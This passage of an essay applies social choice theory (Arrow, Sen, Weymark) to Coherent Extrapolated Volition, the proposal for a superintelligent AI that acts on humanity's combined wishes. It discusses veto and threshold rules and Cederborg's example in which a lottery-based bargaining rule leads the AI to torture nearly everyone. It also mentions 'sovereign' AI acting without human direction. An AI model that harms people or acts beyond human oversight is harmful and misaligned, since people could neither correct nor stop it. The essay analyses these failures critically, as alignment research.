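As the number of options grows, the threshold eventually becomes unanimity. For eight billion people, this happens at eight billion options, and 33 yes-or-no questions about the future are enough to produce 8.6 billion combinations of answers. These figures cover the worst case. If better-informed people disagreed in an orderly way, a much lower threshold might be enough, but the programmers would be choosing it before they knew whether that was the case.

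Even a safe threshold can leave odd gaps in the AI's ranking. Suppose that out of ten people, four rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Seven prefer A to B and seven prefer B to C, which is just above two thirds. The AI ranks A above B and B above C, but it can't rank A against C, because only six people prefer C to A. It could still choose A, the only option that no other option beats under this rule, but those six could reasonably object.

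### A veto for everyone

Designers may want to avoid gaps of that kind by requiring the AI's strict preferences to be transitive. The Pareto extension rule, which Amartya Sen described in 1970, meets this requirement. Under this rule, the collective prefers A to B if somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B. Whenever people disagree, the rule treats the two options as tied.

Suppose the AI can cure every disease (A), cure half of them (B), or leave people alone (C). Ann ranks these C, A, B, and Bob ranks them A, B, C. Both prefer A to B, so A ranks higher. But they disagree about A against C and about B against C, so C is tied with both. Two options tied with the same third option should be tied with each other, but A ranks above B.

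*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) examines the alternative, which for the AI means having no verdict when people disagree. This is closer to what Yudkowsky described. It also removes the contradiction, since the AI never claims that C is as good as A. The resulting ranking is incomplete but fully transitive, and the rest of Arrow's conditions hold, including the one that rules out a dictator. Taken literally, then, Arrow's theorem is no obstacle to an AI that acts only where people agree.

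But Weymark proved that any rule that allows such gaps, handles every profile, and satisfies the Pareto condition and IIA has exactly one oligarchy, as do the rules with intransitive ties that Gibbard studied. An oligarchy is a group whose members always get their way when they agree, and each of whom can stop the collective from ranking an option above one that he prefers. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member. When two oligarchs disagree about a pair of options, the options tie under Gibbard's rules and are left unranked under Weymark's.

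The proof of the veto is short. Everybody together forms a decisive group by the Pareto condition, so there must be a smallest decisive group. Take any member who prefers A to B, and suppose that the collective nevertheless prefers B to A. Now place a third option, C, as follows:

| | Position of C |
| --- | --- |
| Members who prefer A to B | Between A and B |
| All other members | Below both |
| Outsiders | Above both |

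By IIA, moving C cannot affect the collective ranking of A against B, so B still ranks above A. Every member prefers A to C, so the collective does too. By transitivity, B ranks above C. But the only people who prefer B to C are the members who don't prefer A to B, so by the spreading lemma from Arrow's proof they would be decisive on their own. They cannot be, because they are a smaller group than the smallest decisive group. So the collective cannot prefer B to A.

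The theorem does not say who belongs to the oligarchy. If the rule must treat everybody alike, as Yudkowsky wanted, the oligarchy has to be all of humanity, and everyone has a veto. Weymark points out that a larger oligarchy takes more people into account but ranks fewer pairs of options, and one that includes everyone ranks very few. He also notes that the result still holds if the rule uses the strength of each person's preferences but cannot compare those strengths between people. Weighing Yudkowsky's muddled 60 per cent against his determined 10 per cent therefore requires the common scale, and without it the rule falls back on vetoes.

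If each of eight billion people has a veto, very few proposals will survive. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a proposal, about 8,000 people would object. The rule also gives the AI little help in choosing among the options that survive. Suppose it has six spare galaxies to divide among Ann, Bob and Cat, each of whom cares only about getting more. There are 28 ways to hand out all six in whole galaxies, and the rule allows every one of them, including giving all six to Ann.

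### Doing nothing is a choice

An AI that has no verdict still leaves the world in some state, which some people like more than others do. If Ann already holds four of the six galaxies, and Bob and Cat hold one each, every change makes somebody worse off, so the AI changes nothing and Ann keeps her four. If each of them starts with one galaxy and three are unclaimed, ten of the 28 possible divisions leave nobody worse off than at the start. The outcome depends mostly on the starting point, which the rule takes as given.

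A commenter on the Arbital page made the same point by imagining that he became dictator of the world and did not want to be a jerk. He could divide all resources equally among living people or do nothing, and people would justifiably object to either. He agreed that enormous growth could settle conflicts between people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the wider world, and those wishes compete for resources.

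Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing and steering doesn't remove the problem either, because one event can often fit both descriptions. An AI that ends death from old age is preventing deaths, which calls for little consensus, but it is also steering humanity into a very specific future where everybody lives for centuries, which calls for a great deal. Prevention can also add up to steering, since ruling out 99 of 100 possible futures leaves only one. And if each of the 100 would horrify somebody, an AI that listens carefully for "no" could rule out all of them, including the one in which it does nothing.

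People could answer by agreeing on the default, and Arbital gives a reason this might be easier than agreeing on the outcome. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on which experiment should settle it, especially before anybody has run it. Similarly, Alice may expect her extrapolated wishes to differ from Bob's, but while nobody knows what those wishes are, she has no good way to persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow hers instead of his. Counting everyone's wishes is then the obvious option for them to agree on.

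The argument works well for people who cannot tell which procedure favours them, but often they can. The commenter suggested, for example, that rich people might want to weight everyone by their current influence, and people with many children might want to count future generations. He didn't think any one proposal stood out enough to settle the dispute. A vote on the default would itself need a default, in case no proposal got enough support. The programmers, or whatever political process has authority over them, must decide where to stop this regress.

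Arbital suggests that the AI first extrapolate everyone's volition, then put the result to a yes-or-no vote of the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution. They can't edit the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they reject the second result, the AI shuts down, and people rethink the plan or follow a course they agreed on beforehand. This is a clear default, but it gives a small group a veto over the rest of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Arbital replies that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. That seems a fair reason for a veto, but a weak one for weighting it by contribution.

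### Cederborg's fanatics

A bad default can do worse than leave things as they are, as Thomas Cederborg showed in a LessWrong post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He criticised a method that Arbital mentions as a way of giving minorities some protection. The method adapts Nick Bostrom's proposal of a "parliament" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates for the different theories. In the version for CEV, each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. They must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that a proposal with 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but the assumption determines what each delegate expects if the talks fail.

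Arbital now carries a note from 2023 in which Yudkowsky restates the problem with numbers. Suppose the best future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, an empty one 0, and hell −100, and that one person in a hundred sincerely wants to put everybody else in hell. If the talks fail, an ordinary person expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than getting nothing for the other 99 delegates, so they would rather hand over the entire future in return for a promise of no harm.

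In Cederborg's own, darker example, a tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves punishment. If a superintelligence could devise a punishment worth −10,000 and the fanatics make up 1 per cent of the population, failed talks are worth about −99 to a heretic. The heretics' delegates would do better to vote for a certain punishment worth −90. Cederborg assumes that the fanatics would also prefer a certain, lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. Parliament then votes almost unanimously to torture nearly everybody, even though each delegate has served his own side as well as the rules allow.

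The lottery lets a fanatic threaten people, whereas a simple veto would only have let him block things. But removing the lottery doesn't solve the problem, according to Cederborg, because any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everybody else. He blames both failures on the fact that nobody has any special say over other people's wishes about them. He proposes that the AI should ignore a wish about Steve unless the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. He argues that, under any common-sense reading of those terms, the fanatics can no longer threaten anybody.

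This seems to me the right kind of protection, but it has a drawback that Sen identified in 1970. Suppose there is one copy of a novel that Ann finds indecent. Ann would most like nobody to read it, then to read it herself, and would least like Bob to read it. Bob would most like Ann to have to read it, because that would amuse him, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If the AI ignores what each of them wants the other to read, Bob reads the book and Ann doesn't, though both would prefer that Ann read it instead of Bob. Cederborg's rule therefore breaks the Pareto condition, at least for the wishes people have before the AI filters them. The exception for well-being needs careful wording, since a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment is good for a heretic's soul.

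Another baseline is the world without the AI, and nobody may end up worse off than they would be there. This removes the threat of torture, but Cederborg has argued in LessWrong comments that it brings back the veto. Someone who thinks it evil for a powerful AI to exist and let heretics go unpunished would count any such AI as a loss, however well it treated him. A single such person could veto the AI, so this baseline avoids a veto only if extrapolation would change the mind of everyone who holds that view.

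Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's criticism of the lottery. He wrote in a note that it was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining there, and that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV. He didn't name a better baseline. A reviewer on LessWrong liked the post but wanted a smaller example, with five people, some cake, some spanking and one sadist. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals tidy enough to analyse this way.

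Commenting on a later post by Cederborg, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Charbel-Raphaël argued that nobody should ever build a "sovereign" AI, meaning one that pursues its goal without further human direction. This would avoid the problem, but it would also mean giving up CEV. Cederborg pointed out in the same discussion that a proposed alternative to such an AI was one step on a well-known path towards building one. Arbital recommends such a path, with a limited AI first and CEV, if at all, for the second.

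Acting only on agreement works best in emergencies. If the only options are to stop a machine that would kill everyone or to let it continue, no cycle is possible, and the default is terrible for nearly everybody. A threshold of 99 per cent would probably allow the AI to act, as long as no single person had a veto. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give "emergency first aid" and not to decide their future. But he also wanted it to find out what arrangement humanity would like next, and that question has many possible answers. An AI could decline to act where people disagree about the answer without contradicting the theorem. But the more often it does so, the more the outcome depends on the default and on whoever chose it.
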